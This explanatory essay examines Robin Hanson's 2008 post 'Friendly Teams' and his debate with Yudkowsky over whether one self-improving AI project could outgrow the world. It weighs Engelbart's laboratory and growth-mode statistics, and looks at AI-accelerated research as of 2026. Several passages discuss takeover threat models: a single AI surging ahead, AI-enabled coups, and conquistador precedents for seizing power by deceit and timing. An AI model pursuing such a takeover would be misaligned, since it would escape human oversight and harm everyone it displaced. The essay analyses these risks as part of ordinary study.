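# Robin Hanson's "Friendly Teams" argument about trusting a single AI project

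## The 2008 debate and the posts that led to "Friendly Teams"

"Friendly Teams" is a short blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published on 15 November 2008, in the opening days of a long public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson asks whether a small group could take over most of the world economy by building tools that help it build better tools. He thinks this very unlikely, and he ends by asking why anyone should find the same story more believable when the group consists of AI minds. He also touches, in one sentence, on how people judge whether they can trust a team that may suddenly become powerful.

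Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University, whose page *Robin D. Hanson* also lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both men wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how to hold more accurate beliefs. According to a notice of its launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was another founder, and the blog was part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

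*Foom* means a very fast rise of one AI from weak to overwhelmingly powerful, driven by its improving itself. The supposed mechanism is a loop in which an AI that is good at designing AI makes a better version of itself, which is then better at design too. If the gains hold up from round to round, the whole rise might take weeks. Yudkowsky credited the idea to I. J. Good, who had suggested an "intelligence explosion" decades earlier.

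*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose final goals and resulting behaviour are good for people. It doesn't refer to the manners of the AI or its builders. Yudkowsky insisted that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly, provided it didn't kill people or order them around. The term is tied to foom because foom would leave no second chance. Hanson wrote in "Outside View of Singularity" (June 2008) that if one AI in a basement could take over the world within weeks, it would matter a great deal that the first such AI was friendly, but he didn't expect such a takeover.

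Hanson writes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that he and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog from June to December 2008. The debate intensified in mid-November with four posts by Hanson: "Fund UberTool?" on the 12th, "Engelbart as UberTool?" on the 13th, "Friendly Teams" on the 15th and "Friendliness Factors" on the 16th. The last lists fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a race pulls ahead of the others. Each man then set out his general approach on the 18th, and the main exchange continued into December. They debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. MIRI later collected the posts in an e-book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which contains fifty-five posts from 2008, three of them by the guests Carl Shulman and James Miller.

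### The UberTool thought experiment

Hanson starts "Fund UberTool?" by defining tools of type A as *aiding* tools of type B if people use A to improve B. Aid can run in a circle, with A aiding B, B aiding C, and C aiding A. For example (not Hanson's), a better lathe cuts more accurate screws, which go into a better lathe.

Hanson says that tools improve together especially quickly when the cycles are short and the aid is strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each cycle makes every tool 10 percent better. If a cycle takes a year, the tools become twice as good in a little over seven years; if it takes a month, they do so in a little over seven months. If each cycle instead makes them 20 percent better, the doubling time falls by almost half.

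But the gain seldom stays constant. If it halves on each trip, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the tools level off at about 21 percent better than they began, however long the toolmakers keep going. Hanson calls a run of mutual improvement a "storm", and he thinks that most storms end quickly. He writes that no more than three in human history have been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

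A hypothetical company, UberTool Corp, claims to have found the next one. It has picked out a set of mutually aiding tools and wants millions to push them through a storm. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements and concentrate on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. Once its costs have fallen so low that it could enter and dominate most industries, it will burst out and "take over the world" in the commercial sense, without armies.

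The plan clearly depends on the firm's secrecy, though Hanson does not spell out why. If the firm sold its best tools, its customers and rivals could use them to make the next round of improvements, and everyone would advance together, as in ordinary economic growth. By using every improvement only in its own work, the firm widens its lead with each round. But secrecy also prevents it from learning from outside users.

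Hanson then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering an investment in UberTool. The prize is so enormous that even a very tiny chance of success might justify the investment, so he asks what would convince the reader that UberTool has even that chance. The question is clever because it demands an argument for the small probability itself, which blocks the easy reply that a small probability of something huge is always worth taking seriously.

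Yudkowsky answered in the comments that UberTool would need something as big as the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and he thought farming was too low a bar. But he asked why an innovation that looked much larger than farming shouldn't have at least as large an effect. He added that he would distrust an UberTool whose people talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, since people who believed in such a plan would not behave that way.

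### Growth modes and the value of a head start

Yudkowsky took his list of inventions from Hanson, who divides history into perhaps four *growth modes*, long periods that each have a characteristic growth rate. Within a mode, output (or whatever else is growing) doubles at fairly regular intervals. Then a new mode begins with little warning, and the intervals become far shorter. Hanson worked out the statistics in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) and explained them to general readers ten years later in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

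| Growth mode | Began roughly | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years (largest brain size) |
| Humans, as hunters | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

The step from hunting to farming made growth some 250 times faster, and the step to industry about 60 times faster. If another step of that size were to come, Hanson reckoned, the world economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. (Fifteen years divided by 60 and by 250 actually gives three months and three weeks. The faster figure fits better with his 1998 paper, where his preferred model has industry heading for a doubling time of about six years and the next mode for one of about two weeks.)

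Hanson's three exponential modes matched 54 estimates of world output with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best curve of smoothly accelerating growth. But economists inferred most of those estimates from guesses about ancient populations. Hanson added the brain mode as a reference point, and it doesn't measure output, so there are only two transitions to generalise from. He acknowledged this, and when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke off, he gave a probability of a quarter to a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

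A change of growth mode matters to "Friendly Teams" because of its effect on those who adopt the new mode late. Suppose a group with one millionth of world output finds the next mode first. Its output doubles every month, while everyone else's still takes fifteen years to double. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, so the group catches up with the rest of the world in under two years. A rival of the same original size that starts a year later is twelve doublings behind, which makes it about four thousand times smaller. Hanson's own examples are humans displacing chimps, farmers displacing hunters and industry displacing farming.

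The calculation assumes that nobody copies the method sooner, and Hanson had already argued in June that early adopters gain less with each new growth mode. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe.

### Douglas Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson's real-world example was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had come closer to trying an UberTool plan than anyone else that he knew of. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Engelbart proposed a systematic way to use computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. He called his method "bootstrapping". Bardini and Friedewald (2002) explain in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* that this meant building a tool, testing it while still inventing it, and then refining it, with the laboratory's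 own staff as the first users, so that each tool would speed up work on the next. Bootstrapping was therefore a tool-aid cycle, though Engelbart didn't call it that.

Engelbart got funding for his own laboratory in 1963, and the Doug Engelbart Institute reports that everybody on the team, including managers, worked with the new tools. By 1969 the team had about thirty people at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). On 9 December 1968 they showed their system to more than a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, in a ninety-minute presentation that people in the field still call "the mother of all demos". The audience saw a mouse, live videoconferencing, shared documents, word processing and text with clickable links, most of them for the first time.

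Hanson writes that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team then dispersed. Historians broadly agree, but the departures mostly came first. Several of the veterans who had built the system left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. According to the Computer History Museum, the bitter joke was that Engelbart ran a training programme for Xerox. Grants had begun to dry up after 1969, but his main sponsor, the Pentagon research agency ARPA, kept paying until 1974. SRI sold the project in 1977.

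Hanson also credits the 1968 demonstration with introducing the world to email and the web, which is generous. Bardini and Friedewald date the laboratory's mail feature to 1969 at the earliest, and the closest thing to the web that the audience saw was linked text on a single shared computer.

A more serious difference is that UberTool hides its tools, whereas Engelbart wanted outsiders to use his. He showed them off in public, and in 1967 he volunteered his laboratory to run the information centre of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, partly because he hoped that the network's users would take up his system. Many of them found it too hard to learn. Hanson grants that Engelbart also never suggested his team might take over the world. The case can therefore test whether a gifted team with an early start and a tight loop of self-improvement becomes wildly productive, but not what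 such a team would have achieved by keeping its tools to itself.

It is also unclear why Engelbart's laboratory failed. Bardini and Friedewald blame quarrels among the staff and a lack of interest from outsiders. In 1972 Engelbart required the whole staff to join weekly discussion groups, and the consultant who came in afterwards reported a clash of values that was largely unacknowledged. Meanwhile, sponsors and fellow researchers had begun to treat the project as something of a joke. Hanson drew the more general lesson that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky would answer that Engelbart's loop was never strong enough.

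### What divided the two men

On 18 November, three days after "Friendly Teams", Hanson wrote "Setting the Stage", which listed many points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. He thought they both believed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, was already worth thinking about, and would more likely than not arrive within a century. People might get there by writing the software directly or by *emulation*, which means scanning a human brain and running a detailed model of it on a computer. Long historical trends were only suggestive, and mathematics and deep insight could do better than trend fitting and crude analogies. Many people said silly things on the subject, but that was no reason to believe the opposite. Hanson also thought they agreed that some people should be working on how to make machine intelligences friendly.

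Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over which route would succeed first, with Hanson expecting emulation and Yudkowsky direct coding. They disagreed much more about "foom," in which a single hand-coded AI goes suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this at less than 1 percent. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10 percent, which would be more than ten times his own estimate.

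Hanson's figure covers only a narrow event, in which a single hand-coded AI rises suddenly from almost nothing. It doesn't cover a slower rise, one that many projects share, or one that starts from brain emulations. Hanson expected the economy to double every few weeks after the next transition, but he doubted that one small project would reach that point alone.

Hanson traced the disagreement to the kind of evidence each man trusted. He relied on concepts that growth economists had already tried out on many cases. He thought Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few others had adopted, and therefore had to show why they made a single, suddenly superpowerful AI more likely than it would otherwise seem. Yudkowsky had defended his approach the same day in "The Weak Inside View". He argued that past cases are a good guide when the new case has similar causes, but that when the causes themselves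 change, people only end up quarrelling over which past cases count as similar. He thought it was then better to reason about the causes directly and settle for rough conclusions.

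## What the post claims and how its argument works

Hanson had already introduced UberTool and Engelbart in his two previous posts, so he needs only a few paragraphs for the argument of *Friendly Teams*. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. If any team could have taken over the economy with tools that improve each other, Engelbart's was well placed to do it. He saw early that computers were the most powerful invention of his century, he knew in detail what the tools would look like, and he had skilled people working on them.
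2. His team came nowhere near taking over. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive even at improving its own tools.
3. The reason is a general one. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.
4. Small teams have sometimes gained great power suddenly, but Hanson can't recall one that did it the UberTool way.
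5. So anyone who fears that a small team of AI minds will improve itself and take over must explain why that is more reasonable to expect than UberTool's success.

Hanson concludes that people who fear an AI takeover owe an explanation. He doesn't conclude that a takeover is impossible, and he doesn't estimate its probability in this post. A reader could accept the first four steps and still expect a takeover if they could name something that AI minds have and human toolmakers lack.

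According to a summary by the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky came to think that Hanson held Yudkowsky's concepts to a higher burden of proof than his own, without properly explaining why. Hanson answered that thousands of specialists had spent decades examining models of economic growth, and that he had also given specific objections. Yudkowsky replied that those specialists had tested their models only on human beings.

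"Friendly Teams" asks for a relevant difference between UberTool and a self-improving AI project. That is a modest demand, and Yudkowsky offered an answer. An AI that redesigns itself improves the thing that does the designing, whereas a computer mouse doesn't change its user's brain. He found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare the two. But Hanson's closing question works as an objection only if UberTool's plan was unreasonable, and his main evidence for that is a single laboratory.

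### How much one failure proves

One failure is weak evidence about whether success is unlikely or very unlikely. A reader who thought a team as well placed as Engelbart's had a 90 percent chance of taking over should revise that estimate a good deal after the failure, but a reader who put the chance at 10 percent already expected failure and has almost nothing to revise. Someone evenly undecided between 10 percent and 1 percent should move only to about 52 to 48 in favour of 1 percent.

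Three days after the post, Hanson put his own odds of foom below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky's were above 10 percent. Engelbart's story is strong evidence against the view that self-improvement loops usually succeed, but it can hardly settle a disagreement between 1 percent and 10 percent. Hanson's imagined venture capitalist, who would invest for even a tiny chance of success, could also dismiss it.

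It is also doubtful that the laboratory was such a good test, and not only because Engelbart shared his tools. Sotala applies a rule from computing, Amdahl's law, to groups of people. Suppose that a fraction f of a group's performance depends on one capability, and the group makes that capability n times better. Its overall performance then improves by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If writing, editing and finding documents made up half of the Engelbart team's work, and the new tools made that half a hundred times faster, the team would still be slightly less than twice as productive, because the other half would take as long as before. If that is roughly what happened, Engelbart's loop was weak because his tools helped with too little of the work. Tools that helped with nearly all of it might do much better.

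Hanson doesn't measure the team's productivity, so it's hard to tell.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson has a different explanation. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and watched a demonstration of modern tools. A visitor from 1968 who saw a modern word processor would learn that it should have an undo command, but not how to store a document so that undoing is quick, or which menus confuse beginners.

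An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the community would matter. If a good tool needs 5,000 small discoveries and each person makes one a month, a team of thirty would need almost fourteen years, while a community of 3,000 that shared everything and never duplicated work would need less than two months.

This is plausible, but Hanson gives no evidence for the time-travel claim, which covers only *seeing* the tools. If Engelbart had brought back the machines and their software, he would also have had the small insights that other people had built into them. The explanation applies to AI only if an AI would also need a large outside community. An AI might not need one if it could make the small discoveries itself, by running many copies or experimenting very fast. Hanson doesn't argue in this post that an AI couldn't do this.

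When readers revisited the post in 2012, one suggested another reason UberTool would fail. A more efficient way of working costs about as much to discover in a small firm as in a large one, but the large firm can apply it to far more output. UberTool invests too much in efficiency and too little in growth, so it gains little from each discovery. The reader thought an AI might avoid this problem. It could also grow, for instance by taking over the internet, and because it worked without humans, there might be many easy improvements nobody had found yet. This is only a sketch, but it is the kind of answer Hanson had asked for.

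### Sudden power by other means

Hanson says only that he can't recall a small team that gained sudden power through an UberTool process, which invites counterexamples. In 2012, a reader proposed the atomic bomb, an "ubertool" that the United States used twice on Japan in August 1945. Someone replied that the United States was not a small team. The bomb is also a poor counterexample because nobody used the first bombs to make better ones. It does show that one party can briefly hold a decisive lead, and Yudkowsky used it to make that point in the debate.

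The other suggestion, also from a reader, was military coups. Individuals have often taken over whole governments, typically as generals who seized power or as elected leaders who gave themselves unlimited authority. None of them behaved like a firm competing for resources, and the reader thought an unfriendly AI would look much more like a dictator than a firm. The reply was that a coup requires the cooperation of a great many people, starting with the general's army.

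That reply is right about past coups. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report on how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, also notes that even dictators rely on others today, because they need personnel to use force and civil servants to govern. But if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would need far fewer willing people.

Hanson grants that small teams have gained sudden power, so coups don't contradict him, but they raise the possibility that an AI could take over by ordinary deceit and good timing, without any UberTool process. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, collected three precedents in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million people. Two years later he took its capital with about 1,000 Spaniards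 and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. The Portuguese commander Afonso usually had about a thousand men when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, attributes the conquerors' success to somewhat better technology combined with experience in strategy and diplomacy. A commenter objected that European diseases, above all smallpox, were the main reason for their success in the Americas. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Disease also can't explain Afonso's success, which involved neither plague nor civil war.

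Hanson remembers correctly here, because none of the three men won by using tools to improve tools. But the cases are less reassuring about AI. If a modest advantage and some local allies were enough, then showing that UberTool is far-fetched casts doubt on only one of the ways a small group might take over.

### The sentence on trust

Hanson makes only one general remark about trusting powerful teams, in the middle of this argument. He grants that small teams have sometimes suddenly become powerful, and says he is sure that associates who saw this coming "used the usual human ways to consider that team's 'friendliness.'" He then immediately returns to UberTool.

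On a weak reading, Hanson means that people have long had to judge whether a small group they expected to become powerful would treat them well, and that they did so somehow. On a strong reading, he means that AI adds nothing new to the problem, so the methods people have always used to judge generals or business partners will also work for an AI project.

The text supports only the weak reading. Hanson says people used these methods, but he doesn't say the methods worked or would work on an AI. He never names the methods, though reputation, past conduct and sworn promises are obvious candidates. The strong reading also fits badly with "Setting the Stage", where Hanson agreed three days later that some people should be thinking about how to make machine intelligences friendly.

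The strong reading is understandable, though, because Hanson ends the post by describing the feared AI as "a small team of AI minds, or even a single mind", which puts the AI in the place of Engelbart and his staff. In the UberTool story, the team is a group of people whose tools have no aims of their own, whereas in the AI story the tools have become the team. Someone who can judge an engineer's character may not be able to judge a program's. Three weeks later, Hanson separated the two problems as project friendliness and product friendliness.

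In "Friendliness Factors", posted the day after "Friendly Teams", Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor severely dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that this wasn't how he used the word, and questioned whether Hanson knew his position at all. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. In "Friendly Teams", he puts "friendliness" in quotation marks and applies it to people, which is another reason not to read the post as a judgment of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI.

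The conquistadors also show how badly the usual ways can fail. Pizarro got his meeting with the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed him. AI Impacts reports that local rulers often misjudged the Spaniards, who later broke treaties and betrayed their allies. Hanson's "associates" might have done better, since these people were judging strangers, but he offers no cases in which associates did.

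### Yudkowsky's question about earlier takeovers

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart, the post's main example, from the two previous times a "world takeover" had succeeded. He said he didn't mean farming or industry but didn't name the two. Four days later he identified the origin of life as the first. The second is almost certainly the human brain, because he wrote the next day about why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

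The first replicator, a molecule or set of chemicals that copied itself, took over in the sense that everything now alive descends from it. Yudkowsky thought its copying errors mattered more than its numbers. Some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and their descendants varied further, so the process kept finding better designs while no other process was doing so. There was also nothing outside it to share improvements with. Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in this account, so both men accepted that one small thing had once taken over the world.

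Hanson answered the point about Engelbart by citing his June post, *Outside View of Singularity*, which offers three possible reasons why early adopters have gained less with each new growth mode.

Hanson begins with the number of generations in each doubling of the economy. If the first group to find a new way of living keeps its lead for about one doubling time before others find something similar, its descendants have that long to crowd out everyone else. At 25 years to a generation, the first hunters had 10,000 generations, early farmers had 36, and early industrialists had less than one. Hanson admits that this reason depends on the length of a generation, which AI might change enormously. If the economy doubled every two weeks and an AI could copy itself in an hour, each doubling would contain 336 generations.

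Hanson puts more weight on two trends that he considers fairly robust. One is that people have become better at sharing information. Chimpanzees couldn't acquire human brains by watching humans, so those brains could spread only as humans displaced other animals, whereas hunters could learn to farm. The other trend is growing interdependence. As larger regions come to depend on each other, a small group finds it harder to displace the rest. Hanson argues that Britain gained only a little on its neighbours because Western Europe industrialised as a whole, and the region gained much more on the rest of the world. He expected only moderate inequality from the next transition.

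This explains why brains could take over and a modern inventor probably couldn't, but it doesn't quite fit Engelbart. If leaks had been his problem, his tools would have made his team hugely productive, and rivals would then have copied the tools. In "Friendly Teams", Hanson says that gain never came.

The June post is more relevant to a project whose tools do work, but its answer depends on whether AI methods would spread to outsiders as those of farming and industry did. A reader commenting on *Outside View of Singularity* objected that they might not, because farmers and manufacturers find it hard to hide their methods, while an AI's owner can keep the code on a private server, where outsiders would find it extremely difficult to reverse-engineer.

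## Can one project pull far ahead of the rest?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed, for different reasons, that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to take over the world. Hanson thought a good tool needs thousands of small insights, more than a small team can supply. In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", a late November 2008 post included in his and Hanson's book, Yudkowsky argued that people using Engelbart's tools still had to do the hard thinking with their unaided brains.

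Hanson's example is writing. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text on a screen is far better than retyping it. But most of the work of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, and a mouse doesn't help with that. Suppose Engelbart thought that working the typewriter took ten times as much of a writer's effort as it really did. If he expected to make people 20 percent more productive, he would make them only 2 percent more productive. Inventing the next computer tool is also mostly thinking, so his tools would speed that up just as little.

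### Why some gains die out

Yudkowsky described the strength of such a loop with a number, k, that he took from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons from each split uranium atom that go on to split another atom. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. With k at 0.9994, the reaction would have faded. In a self-improving system, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces.

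An illustration (not Yudkowsky's) shows why the number 1 matters so much. Suppose a team's productivity starts at 100, the first improvement adds 10 points, and every later improvement is k times as large as the one before. The gains are 10, 10k, 10k² and so on. Unless k is exactly 1, they add up after n rounds to

10 × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

When k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10 / (1 − k). When k is exactly 1, every round adds 10 points. When k is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

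| k | Points gained after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 99 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | 11,639 |

The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 are similar after three rounds but very different after fifty. Anyone who saw only the start of such a process would need a very precise measurement to predict how it will end.

In Yudkowsky's figures, an Engelbart-style team first becomes 50 percent more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10 percent and then one of 1 percent. So k is 0.2 at the first step and 0.1 at the next. The three gains make the team about 1.67 times as productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01). That would be a good result for one team, but Yudkowsky supposes the outside world has a thousand times as many brains.

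The team also gets most of its technology from other people. If it makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work raises the total by half a percent. Yudkowsky thought that a firm in this position might as well sell its tools. He granted that computer mice came to be used all over the world, but they spread slowly through the whole economy.

An AI that did the thinking itself would change both calculations, because it would improve the part of the work that Engelbart's tools couldn't improve and would need less from outside as it took over more of the labour. Yudkowsky didn't claim this for every program that works on itself. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, can make itself 50 percent faster by processing its own code. But the faster compiler is no better at finding improvements, so processing the code again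 doesn't make it any faster.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (December 2008), Yudkowsky illustrated a strong feedback loop by imagining chip engineers whose minds run on the chips they design. If they always need eighteen months of their own time to double the chips' speed, the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the second nine, and the third four and a half, so the infinite series of doublings takes three years in total. He said this was unrealistic. Hanson objected that anyone can get infinite growth on paper by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns.

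Yudkowsky also guessed that the real chip industry's loop was weak. He thought that if Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old computers, they might take nineteen months instead of eighteen to double a chip's computing power. A former Intel employee replied in the comments that progress sped up almost in proportion to computing power because the engineers relied so heavily on simulation, though he doubted that the physical experiments would go much faster. Yudkowsky answered that he'd had no idea.

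The correction supports Hanson's argument more than Yudkowsky's. If the employee was right, a fairly strong feedback loop had been running in the chip industry for decades, and it had produced steady growth without any firm taking over the world.

### What keeps competitors close together

Even a loop with k above 1 gives one project a lasting lead only if the others can't follow. The factors Hanson lists in "Friendliness Factors" apply to the gap between firms in any race, including one to make better lawnmowers.

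Two of Hanson's factors widen the gap between projects. With *cumulative advantage*, earlier wins make the next win easier. With *lumpy design*, quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. If a product depends on three yes-or-no choices and firms guess, about one firm in eight will get them all right. If it depends on a thousand, luck averages out and nearly every firm will get about half right.

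Information leaks narrow the gap between projects, because competitors copy whoever is ahead. Shared standards make the leaks more useful, since a firm can easily apply what it learns from a rival that builds its products the same way. Gaps also narrow when firms need inputs from each other, because the winner's suppliers then share in its gains.

Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added several more. The most important was *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

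They also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learn. Yudkowsky pointed out that two AIs of different design might each form a concept of an apple, but in an internal language the other couldn't read. Learning about apples from scratch would be easier for each than translating the other's concept, so little of what a leading AI learned would spread to its rivals.

Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" (6 December 2008) that most new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then converge. He contrasted visionaries, who like to start afresh, with commercial developers, who try much harder to match standards and share code. He also thought that an AI would need an enormous amount of *content*, the many small, separable parts such as pieces of knowledge, in addition to its *architecture*, the basic design that everything else depends on. If AIs improve mainly by gaining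 content, and developers share that content, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, quotes Hanson's view that people would need to keep doing this until systems knew enough to read and learn for themselves. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. Developers have since got a long way with general-purpose networks and huge quantities of text. In December 2008, Yudkowsky described a conversation in which someone asked whether he was using neural networks, and he answered "emphatically not".

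But Hanson also wrote, in the comments on "Shared AI Wins", that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows. He was largely right about that, though wrong about how AIs would get this knowledge. They get it by training on text from the internet, most of which is available to every large developer.

### The sum of twenty insights

In "Wrapping Up", posted on 7 December, Hanson reduced the disagreement to how much architecture matters and how quickly a project could find insights about it. He imagined twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective and so giving it just enough power to find the next. Together they would make the system about a million times as powerful. Hanson called this nowhere near enough for a takeover, and said he had seen no such run of insights in AI research, only endless variations on a few old designs.

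If an AI began with the output of one worker, a millionfold increase would give it the output of a million workers, which is still a tiny fraction of the world's labour force. Hanson's judgment is reasonable if the AI has to outproduce everyone. But if those million workers all did AI research, they would greatly outnumber the human researchers in the field, and the next insights might come quickly.

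Yudkowsky objected to this way of counting. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. In 2021 he argued similarly that an AI built on nineteen of twenty critical ideas needn't have 95 percent of the ability of one with all twenty. If the last idea matters most, rivals could seem about equally capable until one of them found it.

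Recent AI history doesn't clearly favour either man. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 because of many small improvements, which fits Hanson's view. But both models use the transformer, a simple architecture from a single 2017 research paper, and much of the difference between them came from more computing power. The transformer was a large insight of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, but its inventors published it, so it was available to everyone.

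### What the evidence of late 2026 can settle

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The laboratories also have stronger models than they sell and can use them in their own work, much as UberTool planned to do with its best tools. So the loop that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about exists. It's much harder to tell how strong it is, or whether it helps one laboratory more than another.

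METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, calculated from OpenAI's published record that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Under the usual rules relating performance to computing power, its decline would be expected to slow.

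This is consistent with AI speeding up AI research, but more chips or better data could also have contributed. The figures cover only OpenAI's models and their predictions of OpenAI's own code, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI was pulling away from its rivals, who may have sped up just as much.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the loop to become much stronger. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) presents a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. This forecast of how fast AI will progress doesn't settle how far apart the competitors will be.

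Economists disagree about how much the remaining human work will limit growth. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Anton Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks people still do. He expects those tasks to delay AI's largest effects, perhaps for decades, although annual growth might exceed 5 percent once AI can do nearly all of them.

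Jones's weak-links argument applies Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure to a whole economy. Jones and Korinek also disagree less than they seem to, since Korinek's warning is about *fully* automated research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, finds it plausible that automated research would make AI much more capable very quickly, but denies that this would be enough for superintelligence in every domain.

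The current competition is the best evidence that leads are small. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the two companies had released these models within the same fortnight. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. In 2008 it was possible to imagine a winner with no close competitors.

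But a ranking shows the order of the competitors, not the distance between them, and outside testers usually see only what companies release. A lead of a few months may also matter more as AI speeds up research. Yudkowsky argued in "Total Nano Domination" that if simulated researchers ran ten thousand times as fast as people, a fifty-minute lead would amount to nearly a year of work. If AI made research only ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of work at the old pace. The gap in capability between two laboratories could keep growing even if the gap in time stayed the same.

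The leading laboratories also look very little like a project in a basement. They are large firms that rely on other companies' chips, outside investors and data that other people produced. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, this reliance weakens any loop in which a laboratory uses its own advances to speed up its further work. If a laboratory makes half of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work increases overall progress by 25 percent. That is fifty times the gain in his Engelbart example, but the laboratory still can't make its suppliers build factories as fast as it writes software.

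So far, Hanson has been right that no small, isolated project would outgrow the world, and that AI developers would learn a great deal from each other. But this evidence doesn't cover a period when AI did *all* of the research, which is when Yudkowsky most expected a break from this pattern. He also told Hanson that it's easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that they won't, as a group, race ahead of people. Close competition between laboratories doesn't show that people will keep up with AIs.

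### Where the two men stand now

Foom combined two ideas, explosive self-improvement and a single project far ahead of everyone else, but since 2008 people have come to treat them separately. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about self-improvement, though he doubts this is the right discussion. Yet *Foom and Doom 1*, which defends something close to the old picture of a "brain in a box in a basement", reports that most safety researchers now consider that picture extremely unlikely or already refuted.

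Hanson has kept his main position. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and could use the resources for other things meanwhile. In 2023 he again granted that one AI might suddenly destroy everyone else, but he thought many people greatly overestimated the probability. From past trends, he expected a transition lasting about a decade, after which the economy would double every few months. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems.

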